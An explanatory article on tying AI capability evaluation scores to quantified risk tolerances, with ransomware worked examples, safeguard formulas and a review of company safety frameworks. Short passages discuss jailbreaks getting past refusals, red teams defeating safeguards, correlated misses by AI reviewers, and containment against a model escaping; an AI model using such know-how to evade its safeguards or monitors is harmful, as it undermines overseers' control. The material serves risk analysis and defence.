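# Key risk indicators that tie AI evaluation scores to quantified risk tolerances

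## What are risk indicators, control indicators and risk tolerances?

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal that an organisation tracks as a stand-in for a risk it cannot observe directly. Banks and other companies used KRIs before they were applied to artificial intelligence. In AI, they start from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, usually something that could help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Proponents want to estimate harm from the test result and compare that estimate with a limit set in advance, the risk tolerance. Much of the vocabulary comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) took the terms from older industries, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) built them into a calculation procedure.

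### Risk as a product

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying three terms: how often something sets off a dangerous chain of events, the probability that the chain then ends in harm, and the size of that harm.

Ransomware makes a convenient example, and it is one of nine kinds of cyberattack that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled in detail. A criminal group of middling skill finds a flaw in software that a small firm exposes to the internet. The group gets in, copies the firm's files and encrypts the originals, then demands money both for the key and for keeping the copies private. For attacks like this the frequency splits into the number of groups and the attempts each group makes in a year, which leaves four risk factors:

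expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $20 million of damage a year. If the groups get no meaningful help from AI, that $20 million is the baseline risk. For their real baselines, Murray and colleagues drew mostly on attack statistics from the years before criminals used AI widely, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model.

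In this example, giving the same groups a capable AI model raises their success rate from 5% to 8%. Each attack also takes less work, so each group makes 30 attempts a year. Expected damage rises to $48 million. The extra $28 million is the uplift, a term also used for the change in a single factor. Expected damage grows by a factor of 2.4, although neither factor grows by more than 1.6, because the changes multiply.

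An average like this can hide very different risks. Twenty million dollars of expected damage might mean a hundred modest losses every year, or a one-in-fifty chance of a single billion-dollar disaster. The full models therefore give a probability for each range of total damage, so a regulator or company can set its limit on the high end of the distribution as well as on the middle.

### From a test score to a tolerance

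Evaluators can't run the ransomware attack on real firms to see how much a new model helps, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Cybench, the benchmark that appears most often in this work, has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024. By late 2025, Murray and colleagues had reported about 60% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

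A score like 60% becomes a key risk indicator only when there is a reason to connect it with one of the factors in the product. For instance, security experts might judge that a model able to solve the harder Cybench tasks would raise the ransomware groups' success rate from 5% to 8%. Campos and colleagues say a key risk indicator differs from an ordinary benchmark because experts have given its score a real-world meaning.

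A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works. In the ransomware case, it could be the share of harmful requests that the developer's filters block, or the number of times a month that users "jailbreak" the model (phrase a request to get round its refusals). Security against theft also needs an indicator, because anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove its refusals altogether.

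The risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer must not exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of economic damage above a stated sum. Where nobody can sensibly put a figure on the harm, they accept a limit on the probability of a described scenario, such as a maximum 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Once a developer has set a tolerance and a KRI threshold, the risk model determines the minimum KCI level that these require.

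A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. Campos and colleagues consider it the most important kind of KRI threshold and say developers should use a risk model to derive it from a risk tolerance. But a company can also choose one through discussion and judgment, without estimating any risk. Most of the dispute over current practice is about thresholds chosen this way.

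### Indicators in banks and other companies

The terms come from operational risk management, which deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guide for practitioners, defines a key risk indicator (KRI) as a number that shows how exposed an organisation is to a particular operational risk at a given moment. Its examples include the number of phishing attacks and staff turnover, since high turnover may go with fraud, staff shortages and processing errors. For a key control indicator (KCI), a company might count the network access rights that are overdue for review.

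The Institute of Operational Risk asks for an explicit relationship between an indicator and a risk, meaning some reason to think the two move together. It also ties indicators to action, as in its example where staff turnover above 20% is reported to the operational risk committee and turnover above 25% to the board. The Institute concedes that the distinction between risk indicators and control indicators is largely conceptual. A count of unconfirmed trades is a control indicator for the department that confirms trades and a risk indicator for the department that has to settle them. Similarly, the monthly count of jailbreaks could be a control indicator for the safety team, which can use it to test the filters, and a risk indicator for whoever estimates the damage, who can use it to spot rising exposure.

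None of these numbers measures a loss. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) illustrates the difference between a loss and a risk indicator with a company that sells on credit. The company's write-offs record customers who have already failed to pay, while the financial results of its 25 largest customers may show which of them are likely to fail to pay. The paper also describes a chain of buffet restaurants that tracks petrol prices because families who spend more on petrol eat out less. A rise in the petrol price is not itself a loss to the chain, and the price is worth tracking only as long as it is linked to customers' spending. A Cybench score is the same kind of indicator, since no firm loses money simply because a model solves a hacking puzzle.

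Bank supervisors mostly keep loss data and risk indicators separate. The Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* lists them as separate tools and describes KRIs as a way to monitor the main drivers of exposure. The Committee's current guidelines, *Operational risk* (2026), still list metrics separately and treat them as early warnings, but simple counts of past events now also qualify as metrics. The same guidelines use "risk appetite" for the total risk a bank is willing to assume and "risk tolerance" for the variation around it that the bank will accept. The AI papers use "tolerance" for the limit itself, which is closer to a bank's "risk appetite".

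A bank that tracks staff turnover as a risk indicator also records its losses, so after a few years it can check whether the two moved together. The AI field has borrowed such indicators but does not yet have much of a loss record to check them against. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm directly traceable to the use of AI systems, which makes it hard to test a risk model against events.

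### If-then commitments

AI companies adopted capability thresholds before they had risk models of this kind. Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (GovAI) counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes the common pattern. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company delays deployment or even further development until they are.

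Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction, but the same structure applies to ransomware. A company would name a "tripwire", such as the ability to guide a moderately skilled group through a complete attack on a small firm. It would then commit to releasing a model with that ability only where determined users reliably fail to get such help, and to storing the weights where criminals are very unlikely to reach them. Because the tests are usually easier than the real task, the company can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

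Such commitments are attractive largely for political reasons. People who expect dangerous capabilities within a year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because it requires little unless the capability appears. The commitment also gives evaluators something specific to test for and security teams a date to plan towards.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and the company commits not to deploy a model past it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic's required safeguards, in the version METR compared, aim to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". Both policies use these phrases where a risk tolerance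 would go. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is young. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark numbers, but a benchmark threshold, like a verbal one, specifies a level of capability and not an amount of damage.

Anthropic, which began the practice, has since changed it. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a capability threshold once it had put the corresponding safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a third version in February. The main parts of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments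 it would not follow in practice. The criticisms below date from 2025 and address the older form of the practice.

### The complaint against capability thresholds

In February 2025 Campos and colleagues compared the company frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found no well-defined risk tolerance, no quantitative or semi-quantitative risk assessment, and no systematic search for risks that the companies had not already thought of. The lack of a defined tolerance worried them most, because without one, risk can gradually rise with each more capable model while safeguards fall further behind. Every developer's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance, but outsiders can rarely work out what it is.

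By December, Murray and colleagues had argued that unless someone measures the risk, nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or justify the claim that they are sufficient. In the ransomware example, suppose a company adds a filter after its model crosses the threshold, and the filter removes half the uplift, so that expected damage falls from $48 million a year to $34 million. That is within a limit of $40 million but not one of $30 million. A company following an if-then rule would have kept its commitment in either case, even if it had never estimated the remaining damage or set a limit.

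They also object to considering capabilities one at a time. Harm depends on how attackers behave, whom they target and which abilities they can combine. A model that makes attacks somewhat quicker and somewhat more likely to succeed might more than double the damage while staying under separate thresholds for speed and skill.

The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent sources for this criticism. The criticism is also a little too sweeping. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes "red teams" that attack a model's safeguards and certify them only if the attacks fail, which provides real evidence about whether the safeguards hold. Google DeepMind, in wording that METR reproduces, defines one of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the additional expected harm over a baseline without generative AI. This definition uses the terms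 of risk estimation but gives no figures. Still, the criticism seems right on a narrower point, because a red team's failed attack does not measure how much harm remains across all attackers in a year.

It is unclear whether SaferAI's alternative can supply the missing figure. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk below a tolerance. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their nine models at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree.

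The proposed calculation has four steps and can fail at any of them. Evaluators obtain a score, such as 60% on Cybench. Experts estimate how an AI model with that score would change each risk factor, for example by raising the success rate of ransomware attacks from 5% to 8%. The risk model combines the factors into a total, allowing for whatever the safeguards prevent. Someone then compares the total with the tolerance and decides whether to release the AI model, strengthen the safeguards or wait. According to Murray and colleagues, the result should be a claim such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion for any model above a certain score.

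## How does a tolerance fix the required safeguards?

A developer can also run this calculation backwards from the tolerance. The developer estimates the risk that a model would pose with no safeguards, then works out how much of that risk the safeguards must remove. According to Campos and colleagues, setting any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third.

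In an invented case, a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. Its risk model puts that chance at 8% for an AI model with a certain benchmark score and no safeguards. The safeguards can then let through at most one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise happen, so they must stop 87.5% of them, or about 88%. In general:

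required share stopped = 1 − (tolerance ÷ unmitigated risk)

With an unmitigated risk of 20%, the required share is 95%. In the formula, the yearly chance is proportional to the number of would-be attacks, which is accurate enough when two such attacks in one year are unlikely.

The same formula gives the KRI threshold if the safeguards are fixed. A developer whose safeguards stop 80% of attacks can meet a 1% tolerance only with models whose unmitigated risk is 5% or less. The KRI threshold is then the benchmark score that the risk model maps to a 5% risk. Campos and colleagues think safeguards are usually what is fixed, because developers have few of them against the gravest risks and can mainly vary how capable their models are. The formula also gives the tolerance implied by a choice of safeguards. For example, releasing the model with an 8% unmitigated risk behind safeguards that stop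 half the attacks means accepting a 4% risk.

If the safeguards can't reach the required KCI, Campos and colleagues say the developer must stop development until they can. Withholding release would not be enough, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and some loss-of-control scenarios could begin during training. Industry practice is looser. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as triggers for "deeper inspection" and only "in some cases" for stronger safeguards.

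*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. No company got more than 50% for its commitment to stop. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest capability threshold, while xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. The graders worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from Campos and colleagues, so the scores mostly measure how far companies have adopted SaferAI's approach. The scores also cover only what companies put in writing, and for Anthropic, that is its older policy.

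### When the risk estimate is wrong

The unmitigated risk is the weakest number in the formula, because it depends on a judgment about what a benchmark score means for real attacks. With a tolerance of 1% a year, an error has these effects:

| Unmitigated risk per year | Share the safeguards must stop | Risk left if they stop 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0.25% |
| 4% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 87.5% | 1% |
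| 20% | 95% | 2.5% |

Raising the share of attacks that safeguards must stop from 88% to 95% cuts the share that may get through from one in eight to one in twenty. If a developer estimates the risk at 8% when it is actually 20%, and builds safeguards for the 8% figure, it ends up with 2.5 times the risk it meant to accept.

The usual protection against a wrong estimate is a safety margin. If the developer with the 8% estimate aimed for 0.25% instead of 1%, it could underestimate the risk by a factor of four and still stay within its tolerance, but its safeguards would have to stop about 97% of attacks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often leave out such margins when they apply their capability thresholds.

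The developer must also specify whether the 8% refers to total risk or only to the risk that the model adds. Safeguards on an AI model can remove only the harm that the model adds. In the earlier ransomware example, criminals caused $20 million of expected damage a year without AI and $48 million with it. To meet a limit of $30 million, safeguards would have to remove $18 million of the $28 million uplift, or about 64%. No safeguard on the model could meet a limit of $15 million, because criminals were already causing more damage than that without AI. So the tolerance has to either apply to the added risk or be higher than the baseline.

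### A fictional pairing

Campos and colleagues give one complete pairing, which they label fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, its developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The levels come from the research organisation RAND, which grades the protection of model weights by the kind of thief it would stop. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, but not against the most capable states.

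According to a footnote to the example, making such links with current methods "remains challenging" because of a lack of detailed knowledge about how AI would cause harm in the real world. No calculation connects the 60%, the level 3 and the 1%, so the example shows only what a commitment of this kind would look like.

The example also covers only one route to harm, the theft of the model's weights. Good security doesn't stop a customer from using the model to plan an attack, so a developer would need another KCI for customer misuse.

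### What developers can measure

Campos and colleagues want KCIs for three kinds of safeguard, which they call containment, deployment measures and assurance processes.

Containment is mostly information security. It prevents theft of the model's weights and, if the model can act by itself, prevents it from escaping. The obvious measure is a security level confirmed by outside auditors. Auditors can check this today, but the formula needs a probability, and nobody can yet say how much more likely a theft is in a given year at level 2 than at level 3. Only two of the twelve companies scored above zero for numerical containment thresholds, and one of them, Google DeepMind, scored 50% by citing RAND's security levels.

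Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, through safeguards such as refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and identity checks. They are the easiest measures to quantify because a developer can count blocked requests or jailbreaks. But companies rarely turn these counts into targets. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% on numerical deployment thresholds, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

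xAI's framework of August 2025 came closest to setting such a target, by requiring that its models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI did not tie this limit to any threat scenario or to specific safeguards. The risk remaining at a 95% refusal rate could therefore be tiny or large.

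That 95% is measured per request, but the formula needs a rate per attack, so the number shouldn't go straight into it. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is seldom enough to do harm, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A developer needs some account of what attackers do after a refusal before it can use the number.

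Assurance processes are meant for models so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model won't cause harm. Campos and colleagues mention one possible KCI, the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given accuracy. Researchers could compute this percentage, but it is hard to see how they would derive a probability of harm from it. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still judged techniques for steering a model's behaviour too brittle to provide meaningful assurance.

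A developer has to consider these controls together because the risks that get past them add up. Suppose deployment measures stop 90% of attacks by ordinary users, which reduces the 8% to 0.8%, but there is also a 5% chance each year that the weights leak and anyone can use the model without safeguards. The leak adds about 0.4%, for a total of roughly 1.2%, which exceeds the developer's tolerance even though the deployment measures alone seemed sufficient.

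### From a safeguard test to a yearly risk

The most complete attempt to connect a safeguard test with a risk threshold is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It describes a hypothetical developer who measures safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. This avoids the problem with refusal rates, because the time includes all the failed attempts.

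Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each member takes. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team tests. The result is an estimate of how much extra time an attacker would need because of the safeguards.

To turn that time into risk, the developer needs estimates from experts of how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The yearly risk is then

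R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage per success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the probability of success for an attacker who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers are willing to spend that much. The integral is the average probability of success across all attackers. Safeguards change *p*(*t*). If an attacker would have had a 20% chance after 30 days of work, and the safeguards add 60 days, that chance now takes 90 days to reach. Attackers who would give up before day 90 no longer reach it. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model and again with no AI model, and the difference is the added risk.

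Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with very uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions that err on the safe side. The model assumes, for example, that the number of attempts per year stays fixed. In the ransomware example, AI also let each group attack more often, so the model would miss part of the uplift unless the developer set a high number from the start. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and a professional ransomware group would need different curves. Still, the model calculates a yearly risk from a measured property of the safeguards, which the Cybench example does not do.

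### Dividing and updating the budget

The calculation so far assigns the whole tolerance to one kind of attack. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among many scenarios, guided by expert advice, the expected benefits of each capability and the company's priorities. A company that cares most about coding might allocate half of its 1% tolerance to cyberattacks, 0.3% to biological misuse and 0.2% to everything else. Safeguards for the model with an 8% cyber risk would then have to stop about 94% of attacks instead of 88%. A developer that leaves out a scenario, or doesn't know about it, will overestimate how much risk it can allocate to the others.

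Dividing a budget is harder when some scenarios end in lost money and others in deaths or lost rights, because these harms don't share a unit. Ziosi and colleagues count combining them among the field's unsolved problems. They also find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise acceptable. Each budget covers only one company, so it misses the combined risk from several. If ten developers each imposed a separate 1% annual risk, the public would face a nearly 10% chance each year that at least one of the harms occurs. Regulators could account for this when they set a tolerance, but a company acting alone can't.

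These calculations can also go out of date because of changes outside the model. Campos and colleagues therefore ask developers to watch external KRIs, such as criminals' growing use of language models or better tools for running them. If twice as many groups learned to use the model with an 8% unmitigated risk, that risk would rise to about 16%, and the safeguards would have to stop 94% of attacks instead of 88%. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking such outside changes.

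Campos and colleagues propose keeping all this in a risk register, a frequently updated record that staff across the company can consult. For each risk, it names a person responsible and gives the risk from the company's most dangerous model before and after safeguards. It also lists the indicators, the KCI level that goes with each KRI level, and a plan of action with dates and resources. In a forum post introducing the framework, SaferAI contrasts the register with the company's risk policy, which should rarely change.

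Most of this work comes before the final training run. During planning, the developer models the risks, sets the tolerance and pairs the thresholds. It also predicts which thresholds the new model will cross, using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The developer starts this early because strong security takes a long time to build, and because once a model is finished and has a release date, the company is under commercial pressure to accept weaker safeguards.

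During training, the developer measures the KRIs and looks for dangers missing from the risk model. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A risk model might cover only what an AI model learned in training, although a user can now give it many technical papers to read. After such a discovery, the developer would have to revise the risk model, and might have to stop work if the safeguards prepared earlier were no longer strong enough.

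### Safeguards that fail together

A developer that needs to stop 95% of attacks might combine two filters that each stop 80%. If they fail independently, both miss only 4% of attacks (20% of 20%), so together they stop 96%. But if both miss the same attacks, together they still stop only 80%. For a model with an unmitigated risk of 20%, the remaining risk would be 0.8% in the first case and 4% in the second.

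*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Real systems lie in between. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports on two AI reviewers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. They missed 5.2% of dangerous actions in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

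Developers can avoid this mistake by testing their safeguards as a set. This fits how Campos and colleagues describe the purpose of a KCI threshold, which is to summarize the safeguards' combined effect in one number. Multiplying the separate failure rates also gives one number, but it is usually too low.

### Attacks nobody has found yet

Even a test of the whole set includes only the attacks the testers thought of. Ziosi and colleagues report that red teams regularly miss failures before release, and that a recent public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on companies' production models. A measured KCI of 88% is therefore best read as the share of *known* attacks the safeguards stop. It is likely to fall after release, when far more people look for weaknesses and share what they find.

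Clymer and colleagues respond to this by having the red team keep testing for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month's delay was acceptable.

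That result depends on attacks being slow. The simulated novices take so long to cause harm that most are still far from finished when the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues say a month is too long if a few days of access would be enough to cause harm. A competent ransomware group may well need only a few days, and the developer would then have to rely on safeguards that hold from the start.

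### Open weights

Everything above assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Some companies instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Containment, which guards against theft, then serves no purpose. A user with a private copy can also avoid filters, account bans and monitoring, because these depend on the developer's servers. The developer can't repair or withdraw the copies later, which rules out the one-month correction. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to models that users reach through the developer's servers, and don't address the argument that open models might make society more resilient to attack.

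The only remaining safeguards are those the developer has built into the weights, and users can undo many of these too. Ziosi and colleagues describe "unlearning", a way of removing dangerous abilities from a trained model, as effective in most situations but reversible with a little further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable. Early evidence suggests that it can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects, though it works less well on simple tendencies such as toxic language.

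Unless these built-in measures hold, an open release brings the share of attacks stopped in the formula close to zero, so the unmitigated risk itself has to be within the tolerance. A developer with a 1% tolerance could offer the 8% model through its own servers if its safeguards stopped 88% of attacks, but it could not publish the model's weights. The KRI threshold therefore has to be lower for an open model, although the tolerance is the same. SaferAI acknowledges in its forum post that thresholds should combine capabilities with deployment conditions, including how many copies of a model are running. It left these conditions out to keep the framework simple enough for companies working from their existing policies.

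## Who sets the tolerance, and do AI companies state one?

The calculations above used an invented tolerance of 1% a year. In practice, a regulator or a company has to choose the tolerance. It needs a probability, whether the limit applies to a sum of money or to a described event. A company that only lists the disasters it wants to prevent hasn't said how much risk of them it will accept.

### The case for a stated limit

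*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should state such limits, which it calls risk thresholds. One of its examples caps how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Koessler and colleagues mainly argue that a tolerance concerns harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may track an ability that turns out to be harmless. A tolerance also makes dangers comparable. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and persuasion might accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this, but a tolerance adds an obligation to act on the estimates. It also requires the company to decide what is acceptable before it has a finished model to sell, when it has less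 reason to be lenient. And a regulator who limits harm doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

The main argument against quantified tolerances is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on modelling and expert judgment, which work poorly for rare disasters. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points.

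A fixed limit may also tempt a company to lower its risk estimate. Suppose the safeguards on the model with an 8% unmitigated risk stop only half of all attacks. The developer could meet its 1% tolerance by persuading itself that the unmitigated risk was 2%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and give each only part of the problem. For ransomware, one assessor might estimate how many groups would use the model and another how often their attacks would succeed, so that neither could easily steer the total.

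Some people object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem, since causing a harm does not always make someone liable for it. A regulator would have to specify which harms count, perhaps including attacks carried out with a model and excluding jobs lost to automation.

They recommend that a tolerance inform decisions but not settle them, because the risk estimates are so uncertain. A company would use its tolerance to help set capability thresholds, and would rely mainly on those thresholds for release decisions, since it can test a capability more reliably than it can estimate a risk. If the estimated risk was too high but the company had good reason to distrust the estimate, it could leave the capability threshold unchanged. An estimate above the tolerance could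 also trigger further tests, or a report to the board or a regulator who might be able to veto the release.

This is looser than the scheme of Campos and colleagues, in which a developer must stop if it can't meet the required safeguard level. The looser rule probably gives current estimates the right amount of weight. But it brings back some of the leniency the limit was meant to prevent, because a company that dislikes an estimate can nearly always find a reason to distrust it.

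### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation guidance allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

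Neither number can simply be copied for AI. If a billion people used chatbots for an hour a day, applying the aviation figure to each hour of use would allow an average of one catastrophe a day. The nuclear figure is for plants, which mainly endanger people nearby. US nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. An AI model could contribute to harm anywhere, and a one-in-a-million yearly risk for each of eight billion people would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year.

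Regulators also set limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, from one in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to one in 10 million for 100. A regulator who adopted this rule for AI would treat one accident with 100 deaths as much worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

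The number also depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. An AI company could do the reverse and make a lax tolerance look strict by dividing cyberattacks into ten types and allowing itself 1% for each.

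Even if a limit has the right unit and scope, someone has to check whether a company meets it. Aviation has good accident statistics for this, but the evidence for AI is mostly expert judgment, and a panel of experts probably could not tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-ten-million risk. For now, a usable tolerance for AI probably has to be in percentages or fractions of a percent. A stricter limit, closer to aviation's, would not protect anyone better if nobody could check it.

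Other industries' methods for setting risk limits may be more useful than the limits themselves. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. Some looked at the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Maritime regulators used a cost-benefit analysis. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis too, because no other industry offers comparable benefits, but they doubt that revenue would capture benefits such as scientific advances.

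### Regulators or companies?

Koessler and colleagues would have regulators set the risk tolerance. The harm would fall largely on people outside the company, so a regulator has better incentives and more legitimacy. It can also consult the public, as US nuclear regulators did for their 1983 safety goals. Until regulators act, Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with their own tolerances.

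Governments have largely left companies to set the tolerance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreed text let them define these thresholds by capability instead of by risk. Anthropic now says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether those developers' arguments for safety are adequate.

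Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also want public bodies to set risk tolerances, but they think AI companies and AI safety organisations have been weakening existing standards. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute and write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate risks and society's representatives should decide which are acceptable. According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers now do both and excuse low standards by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks.

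Khlaaf and West object particularly to how AI developers use safety engineering terms. Engineers write a safety case to show that a particular system, used in a particular setting, meets a limit that somebody has already set. They argue that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to set the limit itself, which removes the independent decision about how much risk is acceptable. They also contrast AI testing with aviation, where authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. AI developers test general models on general tasks, and good results on those tasks are weak evidence that a model can safely help choose military targets. Khlaaf and West fear that if armed forces accept this kind of evidence, civilian industries will follow, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

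For comparison, they give the safety integrity levels that engineers use to rate protective systems. A system at the lowest level must cut risk at least tenfold, and one at the highest at least 10,000-fold. Safeguards that stop 87.5% of attacks, as in the example above, cut risk eightfold and so fall short of the lowest level. The comparison is rough because these levels measure how often equipment fails when needed, whereas attackers search for new ways past safeguards.

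Koessler and colleagues' proposal, published a year earlier, already meets part of this objection. Khlaaf and West want thresholds to be chosen democratically, not abolished, and a regulator's limit on deaths or damage is close to that.

The rest of the objection depends on how people use the model. An electricity company that wants an AI model to run its control systems already has standards to meet, and a Cybench score is no substitute for them. A ransomware group using the same model will not seek certification, and no single operating environment exists for testing what it might do. Khlaaf and West say that misuse of technology is an old problem and a separate one from system safety. They also accept that society may need years or decades to agree on tolerances. Companies are releasing models now, so interim thresholds for misuse seem to fill a gap more than they weaken an existing standard.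 The danger that Khlaaf and West describe arises when someone presents a result below such a threshold as proof that a model is safe enough for a weapon or a power station.

### What companies had written by 2025

In practice, the choice has mostly been left to companies, and their published frameworks show whether they have made it. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of these frameworks, giving equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On tolerance, they looked for a description of the maximum acceptable risk in each area, a version that combined probability with severity, and signs that the company had sought outside guidance or public input. A bare mention earned 10%, a partial treatment 25% and a moderate one 50%. Companies got less credit for writing "may" than for writing "will".

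Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. Scores for risk tolerance were lower. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and nearly all the others were below 10%. Meta did best because it described outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. OpenAI and xAI quantified severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company stated how likely such harm could be before it became unacceptable, and almost none described how they had chosen their limits.

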